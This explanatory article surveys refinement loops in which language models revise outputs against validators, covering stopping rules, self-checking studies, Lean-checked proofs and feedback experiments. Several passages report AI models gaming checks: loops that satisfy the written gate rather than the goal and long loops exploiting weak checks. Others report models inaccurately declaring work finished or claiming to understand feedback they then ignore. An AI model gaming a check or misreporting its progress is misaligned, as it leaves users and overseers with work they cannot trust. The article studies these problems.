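# Iterative refinement loops with language models: validators, convergence and turn limits

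## What a refinement loop is and how it ends

A refinement loop is a cycle in which a language model produces an output, something checks it, and the result of the check goes back into the prompt for another try. The checker may be a person, a second model, the same model under a different instruction, or a program such as a compiler. The model's weights don't change during the loop, so any improvement comes from the changed prompt or from random variation between outputs. People use such loops mostly for code, but also for database queries, question answering and text that has to meet fixed requirements.

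Suppose a user wants a paragraph of exactly 50 words, and the model's first draft has 62. A word-counting program rejects the draft with the message "62 words, target 50, remove 12." The model rewrites the paragraph but cuts 15 words, leaving 47, so the program rejects it again with an instruction to add 3. The third draft has 50 words, the program accepts it, and the loop stops.

The feedback in this run was exactly right both times, but the model still overshot once. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a harder version of the task, in which certain words also had to stay in the text, and allowed eight revisions. Success rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, to 99.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A loop can therefore fail even when the check and the feedback message are both correct.

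### The parts of a loop

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) surveyed the early correction methods in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* and reduced them to three functions. A language model maps the task to an output, a critic maps the task and the output to feedback, and a refiner maps all of these to a new output. The same model often writes and refines the output, so in practice the parts are a model, a validator (whatever checks the output) and the feedback the validator returns. Two more parts matter once the loop repeats: the history, meaning the earlier drafts and feedback that stay in the prompt, and the stopping rule.

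Validators differ in how reliable their approval is. A sound validator never accepts an output that breaks the stated requirements. The word counter is sound for "exactly 50 words", provided everyone agrees on what counts as a word. Jiang and colleagues fixed their counting rules in advance so that the same draft would always produce the same report. A model that reads the paragraph and estimates its length is not sound, even if its estimates are usually good.

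Feedback can contain very little detail. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, tried several kinds on code, from a fixed statement that the model's answer was wrong to the errors and outputs of failed unit tests. (A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the known answer.) In the 50-word task, the equivalent feedback would range from "wrong length" to "remove 12".

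Refinement loops differ widely in how much history they show the model. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) kept every earlier draft and all the feedback in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used a coding agent, a model that can search, edit and run software by itself. The agent saw only its last five tool results in full, and the system cut each older one down to a single line. It solved 18% of a 300-task test set this way, and 15% when it saw the full history. This is only one comparison, with a 2023 model, but it shows that more history does not always help.

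### Notation

Jiang and colleagues write the cycle compactly. Let $x$ be the task and $y_t$ the draft after $t$ revisions, so that $y_0$ is the first draft. The validator $V$ takes both and returns a verdict and a report:

$$V(x, y_t) = (J_t, v_t)$$

The verdict $J_t$ is 1 if the draft meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the report $v_t$ lists the violations. If the verdict is 0 and revisions remain, the model produces the next draft:

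$$y_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_t, v_t, h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, and $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over possible next texts, given its prompt format and sampling settings. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the same draft and report can lead to different revisions on different runs. $T$ is the maximum number of revisions allowed.

In the 50-word run, $J_0 = 0$ with the report "remove 12", $J_1 = 0$ with the report "add 3", and $J_2 = 1$. With $T = 1$, the run would have failed, ending on the 47-word draft. The full sequence of drafts and feedback is called the run's trajectory.

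The verdict depends on whether a single draft meets every requirement, and a revision can break one that an earlier draft met. Suppose the paragraph must also contain the word "harbour". If a 47-word draft contains it and the next draft has 50 words but omits it, each requirement has been met at some point, but the run has not succeeded.

A turn is one model response together with the feedback or tool result that follows it. The first draft counts as a turn, so a limit of $T$ revisions is a limit of $T + 1$ turns, and the eight revisions in Jiang and colleagues' tests make nine turns. Madaan and colleagues instead count iterations, each a round of criticism plus a rewrite. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, count trials, and in their simulated household tasks a single trial could run to 30 actions, each with its own response from the environment. Four iterations therefore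 can't be compared directly with twelve trials.

### Five endings

A loop ends when it reaches a limit, the check passes, a rule detects a stall, the model's output marks the task as finished, or a person takes over. Only a passed check is evidence of success, and that evidence is only as reliable as the check.

A result that passes the check can still be wrong, depending on what the check covers. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 500 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They put one test in the prompt and held back the other two for the final score, so a program could pass the visible test and fail the others. Even a sound check has this problem, because it covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Fifty words of gibberish, for example, pass a check that only counts words. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner,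 André Lindenberg, who warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may differ from the goal behind it.

Limits can apply to turns, time, tokens or money. Reaching one doesn't show whether the draft is nearly right or hopeless. Yang and colleagues allowed SWE-agent four dollars per task, and when a run went over, the system submitted whatever edits existed. This is sensible in a benchmark, where a separate set of tests then scores the result. In ordinary use there may be no second check, and the patch itself doesn't show whether the system finished the work or ran out of money.

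Stall rules end runs that have stopped making progress. In Shinn and colleagues' household tasks, the system reset the environment and began a new trial if the agent took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or if it passed 30 actions. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, stopped question-answering runs early when the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. This saves effort but doesn't distinguish a settled answer from a stuck one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every loop have a hard cap, a budget and a way to detect lack of progress. This seems right, since each stops runs that the others would let continue.

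The fourth ending, in which the model declares itself finished, is easy to confuse with a passed check. In Self-Refine, the model is its own validator, so approving a draft and declaring itself finished are the same event, and models are unreliable judges of their own work. The same confusion persists in current products. The /goal command in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps the agent working toward an objective over many turns. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

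Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command of the same name that leaves the decision to a small, fast second model. The user writes a condition, and after each turn the second model reads it along with the conversation so far and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. The second model doesn't run commands or open files, so a verdict of "met" may be based on the output of a passing test run or only on the first model's assurance that the tests pass, depending on what the conversation contains. Users can also include a limit in the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns", in which case "met" may mean only that 20 turns have gone by. Anyone relying on the result should therefore read the reason as well as the verdict.

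People take over when they lose patience, when they see the run heading the wrong way, or when the loop hits something it cannot get past. Claude Code gives control back to the user after several turns without tool use, and it drops the goal on errors that only the user can fix, such as a failed login or an empty credit balance.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes that every loop record how it ended under a fixed name: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or a spent budget never counts as success. Without this rule, anyone who later counts finished runs will count the exhausted ones as successes. Of 50 published loops that Macedo classified by hand, 74% named their end states.

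### From Self-Refine to loop engineering

The method took its present form over a few months in 2023. Self-Refine prompted one model in three ways, to write, criticise and revise, for at most four iterations. Its scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but hardly moved on mathematics because the model seldom noticed its own errors. In Reflexion, the model wrote a short note after each failure on what had gone wrong, and the next attempt began with the last few notes in the prompt. With this memory, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks. CRITIC moved part of the check outside the model by having it search the web or run code and base its criticism on the results. These results are now dated. Self-Refine raised GPT-4's score from 15 to 45 on a task that required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 tests, GPT-5.6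 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases on a related but not identical task, which required specified words in specified places.

Code was the natural next field because a test suite can check it without relying on anyone's opinion. SWE-agent let the model search a code base, edit files and run tests inside the loop. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of 2,294 real software tasks, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which wrote its patch in one go. In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published "Ralph Wiggum", a one-line script that repeatedly restarts a coding agent with the same prompt and an empty context, while progress accumulates in files. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained a command for recurring runs in March 2026, Codex gained goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April, and Claude Code gained its own /goal in May. In early June Boris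 Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted it and that his job was now to write loops. A few days later, *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) named the practice and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

What the engineer writes, in place of each successive prompt, is a document that Macedo calls a loop specification. It has a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory. One of Macedo's examples is a loop that raises test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests exercise:

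- The goal is full coverage of one directory, and the check is a coverage command that must finish without error and report the target figure.
- In each turn the agent picks the least-covered file, writes one test, shows that the test fails on faulty code and passes on correct code, and keeps the change only if nothing else broke.
- The loop ends in success at full coverage, in "no progress" after two rounds without gain, or in "exhausted" at the turn limit. The agent may not touch the project's automated build system without a person's approval.

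Most of this corresponds to the parts of a refinement loop, with the memory on disk serving as the history. The trigger is an addition that starts the whole process on a schedule or on an event such as a failed build, though a person still starts 78% of Macedo's 50 loops by hand. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* gives a shorter recipe for a single goal: a command, a verifiable condition, and a bound.

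Much of what is called loop engineering is not refinement. Macedo's test is whether the result of one turn changes the next action; if it does not, the "loop" is a scheduled job. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source projects in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 of them, about 0.6%. That is probably an undercount, because loops that run on a developer's own machine leave no public trace. Repository events triggered 180 of the 217, mostly to start automatic reviews of proposed code changes. A review that runs once and feeds nothing into another attempt is not refinement, and sceptics who call loop engineering "a renamed cron job" (cron is a decades-old scheduling program) have a point about those cases.

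There is little evidence that the practice helps. Lulla and colleagues reviewed practitioners' writing and found broad agreement on what a good loop contains, but no systematic evidence of benefit. Much of that agreement can be traced to Osmani's posts. The large figures in circulation, such as 1,300 agent-written code changes a week at the payments company Stripe, are self-reported. Lulla and colleagues have designed a controlled experiment that switches an explicit goal and automatic code-analysis feedback on and off, but have not yet run it.

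## Choosing what checks the output

A validator can err by passing an output that breaks a requirement (a false acceptance) or by rejecting an output that meets them all (a false rejection). A sound validator makes no false acceptances, but that alone doesn't make it useful, since a program that rejects everything is also sound.

A false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong output. After a false rejection, the loop continues with a correct answer marked as wrong in the prompt, so the model changes the answer and usually makes it worse.

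Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured both error rates for GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of right ones. Those rates look tolerable, but the value of an acceptance also depends on how often the drafts are right to begin with. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft is right, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The share of accepted drafts that are right is then

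$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)\,a}$$

On hard Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4's first answer was right only 5% of the time. With $p = 0.05$ and the validator rates above, only 29% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 84% at $p = 0.4$. If every new draft has the same chance of being right, this share is the same at every turn, so raising the turn limit increases the number of accepted answers without making each one more likely to be right.

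The formula implies that an acceptance is evidence of a right answer only if $1 - r$ is greater than $a$, meaning that the validator accepts right drafts more often than wrong ones. GPT-4 did not meet even this condition when checking graph colourings, in which no two linked points of a network may have the same colour. It accepted 5 of 118 right colourings (4%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (7%). Its acceptance was clearly not evidence that a colouring was right, though the counts are too small to show that it was evidence of a wrong one.

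The four usual validators make different mistakes at different prices:

| Validator | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Errors it also missed while writing | Right answers, in some tasks nearly all of them | One more model call per turn |
| Second model | Errors that it misreads or that its criteria leave out | Right answers that it misreads | One more call per turn, plus writing the criteria |
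| Tool | Anything outside its coverage; nothing inside it, if the tool is sound | Right answers in a form it can't process | Little to run, sometimes a lot to build |
| Person | Subtle errors in long or technical work | Right answers they misunderstand | Minutes to months per check |

### The same model

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school arithmetic and question answering in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When the models revised their answers without outside feedback, their scores stayed flat or fell. Self-Refine's gains earlier that year had suggested that a model could improve its work by criticising it.

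The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found that many of the positive studies had given self-correction an unfair advantage. In its question-answering test, Reflexion used a comparison with the reference answer as feedback, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. Self-Refine gave the model weaker instructions for the first draft than for the revision, and in some cases the worked examples for the first draft had wrong labels. Part of the measured gain therefore came from the better prompt used for the revision.

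Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test of revision gives the first draft the best prompt and all the information that the revision will get. If a system searches the web only when revising, its improvement is weak evidence that revision helps, because the model could have searched before answering. This objection doesn't apply to running code, because a program has to be written before it can be run. Excluding unfair comparisons, they found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected its own work across general tasks.

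Some tasks are exceptions because checking the output is much easier than writing it. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, the model can check each name as a separate question. A sentence that must contain certain words is also easy to check. Training a model specifically to give feedback worked as well, though most such methods needed more than 100,000 examples. Models could generally use reliable feedback, though they sometimes ignore even correct feedback, so the weak point was producing reliable feedback in the first place.

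Stechly and colleagues' experiment supports this diagnosis. They gave GPT-4 100 problems each in the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same task with obscured names). GPT-4 wrote an answer, checked it, and tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a sound checking program and varied how much detail the program's feedback included. Finally, they removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

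| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program reports first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program reports all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh tries, no feedback | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh tries, no feedback | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

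Self-checking lowered the score in three of the four domains. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the main cause was that GPT-4 rejected about 96% of correct answers, so it usually discarded the few good drafts it wrote and then timed out on later, worse ones. Its written criticism was also unreliable, and in graph colouring it often referred to edges that weren't in the graph. Among Game of 24 expressions that equalled 24, GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some whose value it had calculated correctly.

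### Newer models, with and without guidance

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, most of them newer than GPT-4, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. The problems included Korean university essay questions, California bar exam questions and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

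Every model had up to five turns. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided for itself whether to revise or stop. In guided refinement, the next prompt listed the criteria that its last answer had failed. These are the pass rates, in percent, for five of the models:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, alone | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
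| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance. With guidance, most of the large models passed 90% of problems or came reasonably close, while the smallest stayed far behind. The ability to use feedback therefore depends partly on model size. The best first answers didn't lead to the best guided scores. GPT-5 had the second-highest initial score but ended well below several models with lower initial scores.

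Lee and colleagues repeated the self-refinement test with the full checklist in the prompt to find out whether the models were failing to identify problems or failing to fix them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 4.6% to 48.2%. When the prompt gave only half of the criteria, models fixed the problems those covered but made little progress on the rest. Much of their apparent inability to revise therefore came from not having been given the criteria.

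The researchers had models draft most of the checklists from reference answers, then edited them by hand. A criterion may name a point that the answer should make, in which case the checklist supplies part of the solution as well as the standard. A user who doesn't already have a good answer can't write such a list, so the guided scores are probably an upper bound on what ordinary feedback achieves.

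Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it reasoned longer, but it still gained little from turn to turn. On average, models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 produced 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer, and it mostly defended that answer instead of looking for another approach. Between its second and third turns, 19.1% of the tracked items went from right to wrong, and only 8.1% went from wrong to right. Law was the main exception to these small gains, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. RefineBench covers no 2026 models, so its scores probably understate what current models can do without guidance.

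### A second model

RefineBench also uses a second model, GPT-4.1, as a validator. Checking Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers cost only about 4 cents and took about 51 seconds per problem in self-refinement, compared with about 3 cents and 23 seconds in guided refinement. The checklist made GPT-4.1's task easier by replacing one broad judgement with ten narrow ones.

Lee and colleagues tested this arrangement by having GPT-4.1 mark the reference answers, which should meet every criterion. It marked 1.1% of the criteria as unmet, and the researchers removed those. In a separate review of 854 criteria, experts with doctorates judged 96.1% appropriate. Neither test measures how often the validator accepts a wrong answer, because the first used answers with no errors to miss and the second assessed only the criteria.

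Small rates of false rejection add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, and that these errors are independent. A perfect answer to a ten-item checklist then fails with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. False acceptance becomes less likely as an answer fails more criteria, since an answer that fails three passes only if the validator misses all three. Adding criteria therefore makes it harder for bad answers to pass, but it also makes the validator reject more good ones.

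It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from using a different model. A second model might catch errors that the first tends to miss, but both can also make the same mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 44.5 points when it checked its own output with the checklist. If only one improvement is possible, explicit criteria seem a better choice than a second model with a vague instruction to find mistakes.

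### Tools

Checking answers with a program instead of GPT-4 raised the score in all four of Stechly and colleagues' domains. The programs were simple. One simplified the arithmetic expression, another compared the colours at the two ends of every link, and a third followed the plan step by step. Because the programs never rejected a right answer, the loop could not score lower than its first answer.

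The amount of detail in the feedback made little difference in three of the domains. With 100 problems per condition, gaps of two to four points could easily be chance. Stechly and colleagues describe the overall effect of detail as very small, but it was large in Blocksworld, where reporting the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Reporting every error was no better than reporting one.

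Fresh tries without any feedback scored slightly higher than detailed feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, with only 15 tries. In the Game of 24, they scored lower with 15 tries but higher with 25. They also used fewer tokens per try, because the prompt didn't grow with each failure. Taking the most common of 15 answers, with no validator, barely improved on a single answer in any domain. Most of GPT-4's gain outside Blocksworld therefore came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. Testing whether feedback helps requires a comparison with the same number of fresh tries under the same check.

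In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) used a commercial checker with more recent models. Four models, including GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each translated 151 plain-English descriptions into SysMLv2, a language engineers use to describe systems such as vehicles or medical devices. The checker returned its error messages to the model until none remained. Of the 604 first drafts, 51.16% passed. After repair all 604 did, most within a few rounds. Because the loop had no other stopping condition, the result means only that every run eventually reached zero errors. The study compared the repaired drafts with the first drafts, not with repeated fresh drafts, so it doesn't show how much the error messages contributed.

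A grammar parser checks only whether the text is well formed, while the commercial checker also tests whether names refer to something and types agree. LaVoie and colleagues give ten examples that pass the parser and fail the checker. A loop that relied on the parser would have accepted files that engineers couldn't load. Even the commercial checker doesn't test whether the file describes the system the user asked for.

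### Proof checkers and very long tasks

Proof checkers are the strongest validators in wide use. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a core program called the kernel checks every logical step of a proof. It rejects many arguments that a mathematician would accept, because it needs even the obvious steps spelled out. But once it accepts a proof, nobody has to reread the proof to know that it establishes the statement as written. Hundreds of thousands of results can therefore build on one another without an early mistake spreading through the rest.

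In September 2026, Anthropic used language model agents and the Lean proof checker to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using 29,500 intermediate theorems. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens.

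Lean's check was not enough by itself. In the first attempts, the agents proved some results but soon lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The work succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements. When an agent couldn't prove a statement directly, it could split the statement into smaller ones, and the graph recorded which of these the larger one needed. Lean checked whether each proof was finished, and the graph used the results to show agents which unproved statements were ready for work. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could find and reuse earlier results.

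People stepped in mainly to set priorities. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally gave instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The kernel also couldn't check whether the theorem the agents had proved was Fermat's. A proof can be valid and still prove something else if a definition or the final statement is slightly off. A separate program therefore compared the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

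*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. The agents tracked their tasks in an ordinary shared database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the main copy of the code. Human judgement went into the preparation, and the agents started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind them, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved.

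The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began from a blueprint with 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the milestones broke down into about 380 smaller tasks.

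Here the check also exposed errors that people had accepted. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one, besides many misprints and small slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its 1986 proof relied on a claim to which a specific group is a counterexample, so Lean would have rejected that argument however it was rewritten. The repair needed a new result, which the project proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, using ideas Solomon had developed in 1976.

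A similar project at Tsinghua University in Beijing builds such interventions into the process. Its system, FormaTheoria, had formalised four major theorems from the classification by August 2026. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 韩 (2026) reports that the system sends its work through an independent review as well as the proof checker, and pauses for a person to decide when in doubt. The review is needed to check that the translation is faithful, because Lean can check only that the proof is valid.

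People are slower and less reliable than Lean at checking proofs. When Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to close. The error in the Unbalanced Group Theorem survived for four decades. But people chose the goals, judged whether the formal statements had the intended meaning, and helped repair the argument when the published version failed. Their attention is better spent on that work than on checking every draft in a loop.

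### Choosing when no sound validator exists

Most tasks have no validator that can check the whole output, as Lean does for formal proofs. Stechly and colleagues suggest combining several partial critics and accepting an output only when it passes all of them. Suppose two validators each accept 10% of wrong outputs and reject 20% of right ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to accept cuts false acceptance to 1% but raises false rejection to 36%. Two calls to the same model will usually share many errors, so false acceptance will fall by less.

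The evidence supports the following order of choice:

1. Give a program every requirement that a program can check, and use the strictest tool available, ideally the one that will process the output in real use.
2. Turn what remains into narrow yes-or-no criteria and have a model judge them one at a time. A second model is preferable if it makes fewer errors on the task, but the criteria come first.
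3. Before relying on that model, test it on a few dozen outputs that a person has already marked, including plausible wrong ones. Work out $a$ and $r$, and put them into the formula with the model's usual success rate. If the validator doesn't accept right outputs clearly more often than wrong ones, drop it and take the first draft.
4. If false acceptance is the larger problem, require agreement between validators that work in different ways, and have a person check accepted outputs when a mistake would be costly. This matters more in long loops, which also give the model more chances to exploit a weak check.
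5. If false rejection is the larger problem, keep every draft and make fresh tries without telling the model that its last answer was wrong. A mistaken rejection then wastes a turn but doesn't push the model away from a right answer.
6. Call in a person when validators disagree or when the same step keeps failing, since the requirement itself may be wrong.

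## Writing feedback that the model can act on

A revision can fail because the feedback was wrong or incomplete, or because the model didn't act on correct feedback. Suppose a program that totals shop bills fails a test because it rounds the price of every item. If the feedback incorrectly identifies the tax rate as the cause, following it won't help. If the feedback correctly identifies the rounding but the next draft still rounds every item, the model didn't act on it. The first failure calls for a better validator or a clearer message, and the second for a different model or retry method.

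A loop's success rate depends on both the quality of the feedback and the model's ability to use it. To separate the two, researchers make the feedback as good as they can and study the failures that remain.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a solver, the model that answers the question, with a feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini. (The first author is not the Jiang behind the word-count tests.) After each wrong answer, the feedback model read the correct answer, a worked solution if one existed, and all the earlier attempts, then explained what had gone wrong. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, for up to ten iterations. It retried only wrong answers, so the score could not fall.

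The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics. Scores usually rose quickly for two to four iterations and then levelled off below the score that an ideal solver would get by acting on all the feedback. This ceiling was lower where the feedback was faulty. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both Claude models came close to a perfect score on five-digit multiplication. When the numbers were in base 16, no model got above 20%, although the feedback showed the intermediate products.

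For the Llama models, the researchers also compared three levels of feedback. The lowest only stated that the answer was wrong, the middle was the solver's own analysis of its mistake, written with the correct answer in view, and the highest was GPT-4.1 mini's analysis. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Llama 4 Scout's final score by 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA. Llama 4 Maverick gained 26.7 and 10.6 points, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6. The AIME figures are rough, since 26.7 points on a set of 30 problems is only eight problems, but more detailed feedback helped on every task.

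With bare rejections as feedback, Maverick reached only about 86% on GPQA after ten iterations. Each question has four options, so a solver that crossed off every rejected option would be right by its fourth answer at the latest. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw solvers keep returning to the same one or two options, even after the feedback had rejected them.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why the two Claude solvers still failed some questions on four tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the solver not following the feedback, and at most 31% to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

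The figures for not following feedback probably overstate how much the solvers resisted it. The feedback model had to avoid revealing the answer, which sometimes made its feedback vague. In one published example of resistance, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, and the feedback advised it to "pinpoint which crop was actually the catalyst" without saying that wheat was wrong, so it chose wheat again. The figures also include cases where a solver attempts a correction but lacks the skill to make it, which may be what happened in base 16.

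### Why correct feedback fails

Of the explanations that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested for why models resist feedback, confidence fits best. They sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, which included the feedback, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers when nearly all the samples agreed, and roughly 40% to 80% when the samples varied most. In an early version of the abstract, the researchers listed overconfidence among the causes they had ruled out, but in the published version they report that confidence predicts resistance.

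The result depends on how one measures confidence. The average probability that a solver gave the tokens of its first answer predicted whether that answer was right, but did not predict well whether feedback would help. Sampling the same question several times is therefore a better way to predict whether feedback will help, though it takes more compute.

The other explanations did worse:

- Familiarity with the subject didn't matter. On questions about well-known and obscure people and things, the researchers found no consistent link between Wikipedia page views and improvement.
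- Longer problems weren't more resistant. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started lower.
- The solvers mostly failed on different questions. At least one of the three Llama models never solved 29 of the GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of these.

The last finding suggests passing a question to a second model when the first gets stuck. The study didn't test this, and the models' failures overlapped more on AIME, where all three failed on 5 of 14 such problems.

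Asking the solver whether it has understood the feedback is not a useful check. In more than 95% of replies the solver said it had, and in more than 96% it promised to update, but the same models then failed to apply the feedback.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more varied, after each failure did little by itself because the solver produced many new wrong answers. It worked better when the system also drew 25 answers, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. Scores then rose on all four tasks tested but stayed below the ceiling. A program can apply this filter by comparing final answers, without relying on the model to avoid repeats.

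### Feedback that a program computes

Even a feedback model that sees the answer can give bad advice. Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed this possibility in the September 2026 experiment that includes the word-count test. A program listed every violation in each draft, and the same fixed rules decided whether the draft had succeeded, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Each of the 19 models had up to eight revisions on 480 cases in each of three families:

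- Exact-length cases set a target between 10 and 500 words and named three to five words or phrases that had to appear.
- Lexical cases required certain words, in some cases at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Compositional cases fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

All the tasks were possible, since the exact-length targets came from texts people had written and every case in the other two families came with a human-written solution. The table gives success rates, in percent, for seven of the models. The first column of figures shows how often the first draft met the exact-length requirements, and the other columns show results after up to eight revisions.

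| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean of the three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
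| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost never hit an exact length on the first try, but correct feedback was enough to get them there nearly every time. Most of the other models left a substantial share of cases unsolved, and their failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

Model size did not predict success well. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had a higher mean than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, and the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus. The ranking also changed with the task. Qwen3.7 Plus beat Llama on lexical cases but did much worse on exact length. A model's success with one kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

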